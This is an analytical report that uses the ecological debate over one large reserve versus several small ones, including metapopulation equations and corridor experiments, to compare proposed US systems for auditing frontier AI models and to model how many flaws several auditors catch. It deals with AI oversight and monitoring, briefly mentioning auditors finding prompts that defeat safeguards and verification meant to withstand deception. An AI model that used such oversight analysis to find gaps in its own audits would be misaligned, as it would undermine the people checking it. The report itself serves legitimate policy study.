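Fahrig's group can point to more than this one data set. Martínez-Lanfranco and Bayne, in *Reframing the habitat fragmentation debate around the inferential targets*, cite an earlier review by Fahrig of 381 effects in 118 studies, which did not find any set of conditions under which most effects of fragmentation were negative. But they consider a single average effect the wrong thing to look for, because most theories predict that the effect changes with the amount of habitat left. They recommend adding a term to the model:

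diversity = b₀ + b₁N + b₂H + b₃NH

One more patch changes diversity by b₁ + b₃H, where H is the difference from average forest cover. A model without b₃ estimates a single effect for all levels of cover. If division adds two species where 80% of the land is forest and removes two where only 20% is, a study with equal numbers of both landscapes would report an average effect of zero, even though division changed the number of species in every landscape.

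The theories predict different values of b₃:

| Theory | Predicted effect of dividing habitat | b₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the amount of habitat matters | None at any level of cover | Zero |
| Thresholds | Harmful once cover falls low enough, often below about 10–30% | Positive |
| Weak competitors escape strong ones | Neutral or helpful at high cover, harmful at low cover | Positive |
| Sensitive species have already died out | Most harmful at high cover, fading as cover falls | Negative |

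If the last of these theories is right, a survey in a heavily cleared region might find no effect because the species that would have suffered are already gone. *Resurrecting habitat fragmentation as a process over time* (Fletcher, Bullock and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that most recent research compares landscapes as they are today and so depends on hidden assumptions about how they changed.

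Some of the dispute is about what "fragmentation" should mean. Martin, Galán-Acedo and colleagues, in *Habitat fragmentation can either increase or decrease with habitat loss*, note that some ecologists treat habitat loss and division as one phenomenon because people almost always cause both together. Others want to measure them separately. Clearing land does not always leave more patches, since it can remove small ones entirely. The combined effect may be more useful for predicting the damage from a new road through a forest, but a planner dividing a fixed area among reserves needs to know the effect of division alone.

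### What planners can rely on

Several small patches of habitat often hold at least as many species as one large patch of the same total area. Large patches clearly held more species in only about 10% of the unbiased comparisons in Fahrig's review and about 20% of the metacommunities that Riva and Fahrig examined. The result may differ for a particular forest or for a group such as amphibians.

Both sides accept that losing habitat reduces the number of species, however the remaining habitat is arranged. In an interview for Jornal da USP's *Conserving biodiversity requires large forest areas and continuous landscapes*, Gonçalves-Souza called small fragments "very important" and said having none would be worse, but urged people to protect larger areas where they exist. Fahrig's group also wants to protect as much forest as possible, whatever the size of the patches.

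Before the 2025 dispute, Nick Haddad, one of Gonçalves-Souza's co-authors, wrote a paper with Fahrig and others, *Principles for area-based biodiversity conservation* (Riva et al., 2024). They agreed on three aims for protecting habitat: to spread it across different regions, protect enough of it, and keep it connected.

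## What links between patches add, and what they cost

The advice to keep habitat connected rests on the fact that an empty patch can regain a species only if animals or seeds reach it from somewhere else. In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins, who was interested in insect pests on farmland, put this into an equation. It gives the condition under which a species survives in a network of patches even though it eventually disappears from each one.

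### Patches that resettle one another

The model has many equal patches, and p is the share of them that the species occupies. It ignores how many animals live in each patch.

If each population dies out at a rate e per year, extinctions lower p at a rate of ep. If e is 0.2, for example, a population lasts five years on average, and when half the patches are occupied, a tenth of all patches become empty per year.

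Colonisation raises p. Migrants leave the occupied patches, mix, and land on patches at random, so their number is proportional to p. Each empty patch therefore gains a population at a rate of cp, where c measures how well the species colonises. Since a share 1 − p of the patches is empty, the whole network changes at the rate

dp/dt = cp(1 − p) − ep

The share stops changing when cp(1 − p) equals ep. Dividing both sides by p gives c(1 − p) = e, so the equilibrium is

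p* = 1 − e/c

*The model by Levins (1969)*, a teaching text, explains that this is above zero only if c is larger than e. If colonisation is slower than extinction, the species disappears from the whole network, however many patches it started in. Ovaskainen relates the condition to the basic reproduction number in epidemiology, the number of people one patient infects. Here that number is c/e, the number of new populations that one population founds in an otherwise empty network before it dies out, and the species persists only if it is above one.

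### Islands with a mainland

In another version of the model, all migrants come from one habitat so large that its population practically never dies out. Ecologists call it the mainland, even when it is a large meadow among small ones. Each empty island then gains a population at a constant rate m, whatever the share of islands that already have one:

dp/dt = m(1 − p) − ep

Setting this to zero gives

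p* = m/(m + e)

*The mainland-island model* points out that this equilibrium is above zero for any positive m. Even a species that colonises badly and dies out often will occupy some of the islands, because migrants keep arriving from the mainland.

The following table compares the two models with e at 0.2 in both.

| Colonisation rate (c or m) | Share occupied when patches resettle one another | Share occupied with a mainland |
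|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 33% |

At a colonization rate of 0.1, each population founds only half a new one on average before it dies out, so the network without a mainland empties. With a mainland, a third of the islands stay occupied.

The second model depends on a permanent mainland population. If that population dies out, m becomes zero and only the loss term, −ep, remains. The share of occupied islands then falls within ten years from 33% to under 5%, or to under 10% if it started at 71%.

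Real networks can have both kinds of migration. Gotelli and Kelley (1993), in *A general model of metapopulation dynamics*, combined the two models and showed that any migration from outside keeps the equilibrium above zero. In a simplified form, their equation is

dp/dt = (m + cp)(1 − p) − ep

If m and c are both 0.5 and e is still 0.2, the species occupies 82% of the islands. If the mainland then fails, the share falls only to 60%, because the islands can resettle one another. If c were 0.1, the share would fall to zero.

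The mainland-island model is the closest ecological match for small auditors tied to a core. By analogy, auditors that get their methods and their access to AI models only through the core could decline if the core closed or lost its funding, while auditors that also supported one another might continue. Nobody has measured anything like m, c or e for auditors, so the equations cannot be used to estimate how likely this is.

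A mainland can also weaken without disappearing. *Local and Regional Determinants of Colonisation-Extinction Dynamics* followed root voles on 15 small islands near a larger population. Vole numbers on the islands were only loosely related to mainland numbers in the same season (a correlation of 0.40) but closely related to mainland numbers one season earlier (0.86). We would expect this delay if migrants from the mainland were filling the islands, although a correlation cannot rule out other causes.

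Evidence that real species follow either equation is mixed. Gotelli and Kelley used ten years of records for three fish species at ten stations on the Cimarron River in Oklahoma. They found no sign that colonisation or extinction depended on how many stations already had the fish, so the mainland-island model fitted best. But the rates varied between stations or years, and both models assume constant rates. Vergara, Saravia-Zepeda and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Is metapopulation patch occupancy in nature well predicted by the Levins model?* that the evidence for Levins's version was still inconclusive.

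Neither model can settle the SLOSS debate, because a single large reserve has no neighbour to resettle it. *Estimating Extinction Risk with Metapopulation Models of Large-Scale Fragmentation* warns that such models can therefore rank a large continuous habitat below two tiny patches. The paper corrects for this by letting survivors of a disaster in a large patch repopulate it.

### The corridor experiment at Savannah River

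The best field evidence on links comes from an experiment at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. *Ongoing accumulation of plant diversity through habitat connectivity in an 18-year experiment* (Damschen, Brudvig and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

The experiment has ten landscapes, each with five patches cleared in a dense pine plantation. The researchers are restoring the patches to longleaf pine savanna, a threatened habitat. In each landscape, four patches surround a central one of one hectare. Corridors 150 metres long and 25 metres wide link only some of the outer patches to the centre.

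A corridor adds 0.375 hectares of habitat, so the researchers gave every outer patch the same total area, 1.375 hectares, to rule out extra space as the cause of any difference. They chose at random which patches to link, and the linked and unlinked patches started with similar numbers of species.

Over 18 years the team recorded which plant species grew in each patch, 239 in all. In linked patches the annual colonisation rate was 5% higher and the annual extinction rate 2% lower. These small differences accumulated until linked patches had an average of 200 species, about 14% more than the 176 in unlinked patches. Under the species-area formula, with z at 0.25, an unlinked patch would have to be about two-thirds larger to have as many species as a linked one.

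The gap was still growing at the end. In an interview for *Scientists connected fragments of pine savanna and new species keep showing up* (Tyrrell, 2019), Damschen compared it to compound interest. Most experiments on fragmented habitat last one to five years, too short to show most of the effect.

The experiment compares linked patches with unlinked ones. It does not include a single large patch of the same total area, so it cannot show whether linked small patches hold more species than one large patch.

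The averages of 200 and 176 are also counts per patch (alpha diversity), which can rise without raising the total across all patches (gamma diversity). If two patches each gain 24 species that already grow in the other, alpha diversity rises but gamma diversity stays the same. Finally, plants were still arriving on the newly restored land, so the result is stronger evidence about restoring habitat than about protecting old forest that is slowly losing species.

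Links can also keep a species in a patch where it would otherwise die out. From 2001 to 2008, researchers tried to eliminate the Rocky Mountain Apollo butterfly from two neighbouring meadows in Alberta by catching every adult they saw. They removed 4,830 butterflies and cut reproduction there by more than 75%, but the species was still present at the end. *Immigration allows population persistence and maintains genetic diversity* (Park, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) analysed DNA from 471 samples and found that the population had kept its genetic diversity, which it should have lost if a few survivors had kept it going. The pattern pointed to steady immigration from several surrounding meadows.

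### What else travels along links

A corridor that helps one species move may also help its predators and diseases spread, and a corridor of dry vegetation can carry fire. *Infectious disease in animal metapopulations* models infected animals that move between patches and germs that survive in the environment. In that model, a patch can remain contaminated after its population has died out and could infect animals that arrive later.

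Links can also undo the benefit of spreading risk. In the earlier example of five reserves, each with a 1 in 16 chance of fire per year, links that let survivors refill the burnt reserves made extinction extremely rare. But if every fire spreads along the links to all five reserves, a single fire kills every animal. The chance of at least one fire is 1 − (15/16)^5, or about 28% a year, compared with 6% for the single large reserve in that example. This assumes that a large reserve catches fire no more often than a small one, which favours the large reserve.

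Movement can also kill animals directly. Govindan and Swihart (2012), in *Experimental Beetle Metapopulations Respond Positively to Dynamic Landscapes and Reduced Connectivity*, kept red flour beetles in boxes of four small dishes. Two dishes held flour, where the beetles could breed, and two held sugar, where adults could survive but not breed. The beetles left each dish through a hole in its side. To compare high and low connectivity, the researchers placed the holes 1.5 millimetres higher in one set of boxes, which cut departures to about a sixth.

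After about 15 generations, the boxes with low connectivity had more adults. In the boxes with high connectivity, about two and a half times as many adults had died between the dishes, and the populations had declined faster. But in boxes where the beetles could not leave their dishes at all, numbers rose briefly and then every population died out. The experiment was small, with three boxes for each combination of conditions. Averaged over the whole period, the difference between high and low connectivity was slight, and the faster decline under high connectivity was the clearer result.

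Govindan and Swihart also cite Molofsky and Ferdy's experiment on a small herb, in which more migration led to more extinction when all the populations rose and fell together. A population can rescue its neighbour only if the two do not crash at the same time, and frequent migration tends to synchronise them.

The most recent of these experiments measured deaths and colonisation in the same landscapes. Argote, Geslin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond network-based approaches*, released 20 springtails, which are tiny soil animals, into one of four patches surrounded by felt, on which springtails soon die. In some landscapes, strips of cotton connected the patches. The cotton was easier to cross than the felt but had no food.

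When the patches were 38 centimetres apart, landscapes without links had the largest total populations. Cotton strips helped the animals settle more patches, but more of the released adults died where the strips were long. Small cotton squares laid out as stepping stones did not increase the number of patches settled compared with bare felt.

The unlinked populations were larger, but they lived almost entirely in the patch where they had started, so one accident there could have destroyed them. The experiment lasted only 12 weeks, about three generations, and no population died out in that time. It therefore measured the drawbacks of links but could show little about their main benefit, which is recovery after a local extinction.

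Argote and colleagues also tested plastic tubes, which many earlier laboratory experiments used as corridors. An animal in a tube can only go forward or back, so it seldom gets lost, but an animal in a real corridor can wander off the edge. Links may therefore have different effects in a real landscape than in experiments with tubes.

### Linked small patches against one large patch

A direct test has to compare several linked patches with one patch of the same total size. Wolfe, Hammill and colleagues (2022) did this in the laboratory in *Landscape configuration affects probability of apex predator presence and community structure*. They put 48 millilitres of liquid in one well or split it among four or six, then added eight species of single-celled organisms, three of them top predators. They used a pipette to move organisms to neighbouring wells or to any well in the set, and in some sets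 they moved none.

After 21 days, or about 21 generations, the sets of several wells had lost fewer species than the single large well. They also had higher gamma diversity, measured by an index that combines the number of species with how evenly individuals are divided among them. This agrees with the experiment by Hammill and Clements, in which nothing moved between patches.

Movement between neighbouring wells had no significant effect on extinctions, gamma diversity or the presence of top predators. Movement to any well helped the two specialist predators survive, even when the researchers discarded 80% of the organisms on the way. But when they discarded only 20%, this movement also made the wells more alike.

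The third top predator, *Stentor*, is much larger than the other two and eats four of the five prey species. It survived best in the single large well, and its feeding may explain why that well lost more of the other species. A planner who wanted to protect *Stentor* would have chosen the large well, although it was worse for the community. Gamma diversity was highest where large and small wells alternated, perhaps because the large ones supported *Stentor* and the small ones sheltered its competitors and prey.

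In *Persistence of an extinction-prone predator-prey interaction through metapopulation dynamics*, Holyoak and Lawler (1996) kept a single-celled predator and its prey in groups of 9 or 25 small linked bottles, and in undivided containers of the same total volume. Both species persisted in the linked bottles for 130 days, more than 400 generations of the predator, and Holyoak and Lawler concluded that dividing the habitat had helped them survive longer. In an undivided container, the predators can eat all the prey and then starve, but in linked bottles some prey can survive in another bottle and spread again.

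Other tests have favoured one large habitat. Ovaskainen cites two laboratory experiments, one with fruit flies and one with bacteria and protozoa, in which species lasted longest when the habitat was in one piece. Laboratory habitats face few disturbances such as storms or droughts, so spreading risk across patches is worth less there, which probably favours the large habitat. Of the nine studies of survival time that Ovaskainen lists, most of them mathematical models, six favoured a single large patch. As of 2002, no field study appeared to have compared how long a species survives in one large patch with how long it survives in several small ones.

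Even well-linked small reserves do not always do better than a large one. *Single large or several small marine reserves for the Caribbean spiny lobster?* (2002) modelled one large reserve and six small ones in a sound in the Bahamas, with each arrangement covering 20% of the coastal habitat. The large reserve ranked higher for fishery yield, larval production and population growth, though the differences were not always significant. The paper recommends large regional reserves within a wider network, "barring local catastrophes".

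Whether a species benefits more from extra patches or from large reserves may depend on how well it disperses. *Old concepts, new challenges*, a review of conservation under climate change, recommends adding patches first for species that disperse well. It expects large reserves to benefit species that disperse poorly, if the climate there remains suitable. *Creating Larger and Better Connected Protected Areas* found that better links between reserves lower the risk of extinction for big game in southern Africa, but that animals unable to move between reserves on their own are at greater risk in small ones.

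The argument that linked small patches hold at least as many species as one large reserve therefore combines two separate findings. Field surveys have often found as many species in several small patches as in a large one, or more, and the Savannah River experiment found that links raise the number of species in each patch. The argument should hold if both findings apply to the same species in the same place, and if the links do not make the patches too similar or spread disasters between them. Neither the surveys nor the experiment tested all of this together.

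The evidence that linked small patches do better than one large reserve is weaker. It comes mainly from laboratory experiments on a few microscopic species, and others contradict it. It does not cover animals that need a large area, or survival over centuries.

The small patches in the field surveys may also have depended on colonists from larger habitats nearby. To the extent that they did, the surveys are evidence for small patches together with a large one rather than small patches alone.

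## How AI evaluation is organised in 2026, and the designs proposed

The British and American governments test advanced AI models with their own staff, but only when developers let them. Private organisations such as METR also test models by agreement with the developers. In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed licensing private auditors and requiring the largest developers to hire them. The White House persuaded six companies to promise to hire an auditor by the end of the year, although no law requires them to.

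To place such a design between one large institute and several small auditors, it helps to know who licenses the auditors, who chooses among them, who pays them and who receives their reports. These details show whether the design has a core and, if so, how much the core controls.

### Two government institutes

The British AI Security Institute is the closest existing match for the single large institute, although it depends on developers to submit their models. Its American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older name because the main proposal for expanding the centre uses it.

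According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and administration, CAISI's budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for extra computing power. All six companies in the White House agreement are American, yet the larger of the two institutes is British. In the terms of the reserve debate, the United States has only a small reserve of its own.

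The government fired one CAISI director within days of the appointment in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now acting director.

CAISI's place in the government is changing too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials under Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, according to ABC News, two former officials described a request for CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money.

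CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safe particular AI systems are, and in August Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance on how others should run tests. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives to someone attempting a task.

The centre's access to models depends on agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. In June the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An executive order the same month left access before release voluntary.

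### Private auditors under a public overseer

Two of the better-known private auditors are METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people. Both are much smaller than the accounting firms that audit listed companies, and no federal agency licenses them.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed to turn this kind of work into a profession. They note that outsiders cannot check whether a developer's safety claims are accurate. Making developers publish more would not be enough, because some relevant details are legitimately secret and others mean little to non-experts. An auditor with access to confidential information could check the claims and tell the public whether they are accurate.

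Audits vary in depth, so the proposal sorts them into four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that is meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Without such levels, a developer could present a brief check as a thorough one.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the model for the proposed "auditor of auditors", registers and inspects American accounting firms but does not assign them to companies. A committee of each listed company's board chooses its accounting firm and sets the fee. A government could create a similar overseer for AI auditors without letting developers choose their auditors or set the fees. Critics of letting developers choose have proposed a clearinghouse between developers and auditors.

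### The Great American AI Act: a core that tests and licenses

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced the first detailed proposal in Congress for a system with a core. On 4 June they published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

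The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a bill that would give CAISI a much larger role and establish it by law. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. The centre could also charge fees and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. At $250,000 per person, $100 million would pay for 400 people, or fewer if the centre also spent heavily on computing power.

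CAISI would continue to evaluate AI systems itself. It would also license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire.

An IVO would check whether the developer follows its own "frontier AI framework", a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether the plan is good enough. The second check matters because a developer could easily follow a weak plan. If a developer's plan commits it to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the IVO would check that the developer ran the tests and whether they would catch a dangerous model.

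The developer would choose a licensed IVO and presumably pay it. The IVO would report to CAISI, and state attorneys general could also request the reports. CAISI could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

This design comes closest to a large patch surrounded by small ones. CAISI could check directly whether an IVO had missed something by testing the same model and comparing the results. The summary does not list such comparisons among CAISI's duties.

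Obernolte also has a separate bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre could therefore grow even if Congress never set up a system of licensed auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act: a core that licenses but does not test

Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

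The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention CAISI. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for their work, but the bill gives this official no laboratory or testing staff. CAISI could continue alongside the new system, but nothing in the bill would connect CAISI's tests with the IVOs' reports.

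The bill also splits the IVO's two tasks. Developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Any competent third party could do this audit without a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an IVO to assess continually whether their frameworks and practices are adequate.

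A start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million would therefore need the yearly audit but not an IVO. Under the June draft it would need neither, because its revenue is below $500 million.

In both cases the developer chooses its auditor or IVO. It may pay the yearly auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs does not specify who pays them, though presumably the developer that hires them would. IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources.

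The developer receives the yearly audit, publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and sends the redacted copy to the Under Secretary. An IVO instead submits its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months, so the developer cannot negotiate over the final report before the government sees it.

#### How alike the IVOs would be

Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant for a licence would submit a plan proposing its own benchmarks, technologies and methods. IVOs could therefore differ from one another, as small auditors must if they are to find different flaws. But the Under Secretary would judge all the plans, with advice from the same panels of experts, and could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Applicants might copy whichever plan won approval first.

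An IVO could also hand parts of its work to specialists while remaining responsible for the report. This would let a small IVO cover subjects its own staff do not know well. But if all the IVOs hired the same cyber security firm, they would share that firm's blind spots.

IVOs might also disagree for reasons unrelated to flaws. The bill treats the handling of catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because one expects greater benefits from the model. Hiring both would then reveal a disagreement about values without finding any more flaws.

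#### What the core could do with a finding

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings or after a serious incident. The text does not require the same IVO to carry it out, so the Under Secretary could probably get a second opinion from another IVO.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger persisted. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model over such a risk except through this procedure.

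Private auditors would thus share the search for dangers, while a single official decided how to respond to the most serious ones. Better coverage of dangers would achieve little if that official did not act.

#### When the duty would start

Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one that could take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days allowed for writing the rules, the deadline would fall in mid-2028 at the earliest. If the Under Secretary never licensed an IVO, the requirement would never take effect. In this respect the IVOs would depend on the core as islands depend on a mainland.

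The yearly audit is less exposed to this danger because it would become compulsory one year after the bill became law, whether or not the Under Secretary had licensed any IVOs.

The sponsors appear to doubt that enough auditors exist. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones out of the market.

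*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

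### What the states could still require

States have begun to write their own rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. As signed, the law did not require them to hire any.

Both federal proposals would limit such laws. The June draft would override state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects and has no end date. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still make rules for the AI systems their own governments buy, so a state could probably refuse to buy from a developer that had not been audited.

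State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. They could request the IVOs' reports and could sue developers that broke the rules, unless the federal Attorney General had already sued over the same violation.

The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, and a developer that had to satisfy many different audit laws would spend a lot on paperwork. But a single federal licensing system also concentrates risk, because if the Under Secretary licensed weak auditors, no state could require developers to hire better ones. Several states with their own licensing systems would be less likely to make the same mistake at once, provided they did not copy one another.

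### The White House accord: auditors without a core

In September, while the bills were pending, six developers signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The commitment's four points centre on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

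The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published deadlines in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, referring to xAI by the name of its parent company, SpaceX. By 31 December 2026, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

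The order of these steps is odd, because an auditor hired at the end of December may have no company standards to check until a month later. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December 2026 and receiving the first report in 2028.

Nobody licenses the auditors. Each company chooses and hires its own, so it presumably pays them too. The published deadlines do not specify a recipient for the report. In November, before the White House set the deadlines, ABC News noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

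A White House task force agreed the dates with the companies, but the deadlines give it no role in licensing auditors or comparing their findings. The accord therefore resembles the arrangement of small, unlinked auditors in the SLOSS comparison. If each company hired one auditor, six would take part, or fewer if some companies chose the same firm.

### How the designs compare

The table below lists the American designs for using private auditors. The Great American AI Act and the two parts of the FRONTIER Act are proposals, while the accord is a voluntary agreement already in place.

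| Design | Who licenses the auditor | Who chooses | Who pays | Who receives the report first | What the core does besides licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Developer | Presumably the developer | CAISI | Tests AI systems and writes voluntary standards |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Nobody | Developer | Developer | Developer | Receives a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Under Secretary | Developer | Presumably the developer | Under Secretary and developer together | Sets minimum requirements and can order extra assessments |
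| White House accord | Nobody | Developer | Presumably the developer | Unspecified | There is no core |

Of these arrangements, only the British institute resembles the single large option, and the accord is the only one without a core. The two congressional proposals and the January plan by Brundage and colleagues all combine small auditors with a core, but have little else in common. Under the June draft, the core would be CAISI, as a testing laboratory that also issues licences. Under the July bill, it would be a licensing office inside a department that can halt a model. Under the January plan, it would be an overseer that mainly supervises auditors.

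Evidence about one of these cores may therefore have little bearing on another. Evidence that large teams can find flaws that small ones cannot would support the June draft's version of CAISI, but not an Under Secretary without a laboratory. Evidence that inspections make auditors more careful would support a licensing office, even one that never tests a model.

The comparison with reserves is also weakened because each of the American designs requires a developer to hire only one auditor for a given task. Several auditors can improve coverage only if they examine the same model. If six developers each hire a different firm, the country has six auditors, but only one examines each model. There is then no second list of findings to combine with the first, so coverage of each model is limited to what its one auditor finds.

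The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers slightly more than this, since the yearly auditor and the IVO would both check whether a developer follows its framework. However, the bill does not forbid a developer from hiring the same firm for both jobs. A second independent look at the model itself would require either an order from the Under Secretary or the developer's agreement to a test by CAISI or the British institute.

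## Coverage: whether different auditors find different flaws

Suppose a government, unlike the sponsors of the American designs, pays five small auditors to test the same model. Whether they do better than one institute with the same total budget depends on how much their lists of flaws differ, which is the counterpart of beta diversity.

Take a model with 100 serious flaws. The institute finds 70 of them, and each small auditor, with a fifth of the staff, finds 25. If the five err independently, a flaw has a 75% chance of escaping each auditor, whatever the others find. Together they find

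1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%

of the flaws, more than the institute.

Now suppose that 20 of the flaws are invisible to all the small auditors, perhaps because all five test the model only in English. These flaws are a shared blind spot. Each auditor still finds 25 flaws, but they all come from the other 80, so each of those has a 31% chance of turning up on a given list. The total falls to

0.8 × (1 − 0.6875^5) ≈ 68%

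and the institute does slightly better. With these numbers, the two arrangements tie when the blind spot contains about 15% of the flaws.

A blind spot also limits what extra auditors can add. Ten independent auditors would find 94% of the flaws, while ten who share the blind spot would find 78%, and adding more auditors could never raise that above 80%.

The difference is hard to see in any two reports. Two independent auditors would find about six of the same flaws on average, and two with the blind spot would find about eight. A government comparing two auditors' lists could not tell whether five such auditors would find more flaws than the institute.

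The total falls even if every flaw can be found, as long as some are harder to find than others. Suppose each auditor has a 45% chance of finding any of the 50 easier flaws and a 5% chance of finding any of the 50 harder ones. Each still finds 25 on average, but five auditors together find only about 59 of the 100. Their lists overlap because the same flaws are easier for all of them to find, even if they share no staff or tools.

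The result is also sensitive to the invented figure of 25%. If each small auditor found 20% of the flaws, five together would find only 67%, even without a blind spot. If each found 30%, the five would find 72% even with the blind spot.

### How many auditors have to agree

These totals count a flaw as found if any one auditor reports it. Ecologists count species the same way, because a species that survives in one patch is saved even if the other patches have lost it. But an auditor can also report a flaw that isn't there. If each of the five auditors independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a given harmless behaviour for a serious flaw, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

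To avoid acting on so many false alarms, a government could wait until several auditors agreed. The table shows the drawback this would have if the five auditors err independently.

| Auditors who must agree | Real flaws that cause an alarm | Harmless behaviours that cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 76% | 23% |
| Two of five | 37% | 2.3% |
| Three of five | 10% | 0.1% |

With a majority rule, the five auditors together would catch fewer flaws than any one of them alone. Majority voting helps when each voter is usually right, but each of these auditors misses a given flaw three times out of four.

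In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) studied the same trade-off in organisations that choose which projects to pursue. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz argued that an organisation's structure affects how these errors add up. In what they call a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one evaluator approves it. In a hierarchy, each higher level considers only the projects that the lower levels have approved, so every level must agree. If we treat raising an alarm as approving a project, the first row of the table is a polyarchy. A hierarchy of five auditors would raise an alarm only if all five agreed, and would catch one real flaw in a thousand.

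Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many members of a committee should have to approve a project. The answer depends on how accurate the members are and on the number

β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁)

For alarms, α is the share of suspicious behaviours that are real flaws, z₁ is the benefit of acting on a real flaw, and z₂ is the loss from acting on a false alarm. Suppose there are ten harmless suspicious behaviours for every real flaw, and z₁ is ten times z₂. Then β is 1.

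For the five auditors here, their condition makes the best threshold one alarm when β is between about 0.3 and 1.9, two when it is between 1.9 and 12, and three only when it is above 12. If a false alarm did as much harm as catching a real flaw did good, β would be 10 and the best threshold would be two. For flaws that could kill many people, z₁ is very large, which favours acting on a single report.

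In the committee model, members err independently and report only "yes" or "no". But an auditor can often supply evidence that others can check. If it finds a prompt that defeats an AI model's safeguards, anyone with access to that model can try the prompt. A core could therefore check each alarm instead of counting how many auditors raised it.

Suppose the core confirms 95% of the real flaws reported to it and wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless behaviours. About 72% of real flaws would then lead to action, along with 2.3% of harmless behaviours. This catches almost twice as many real flaws as requiring two auditors to agree, with the same rate of false alarms. It also saves work, because the core examines only what an auditor has reported. The extra assessments in the FRONTIER Act could be used to check auditors' reports in this way.

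Checking works less well when auditors disagree about value judgments, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The government then has to decide how many objections should count.

A rule that requires only one favourable report has the opposite effect. If a model has one serious flaw and each of five auditors has a 25% chance of finding it, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will miss it. A developer who could choose which report to publish would almost always have a clean one.

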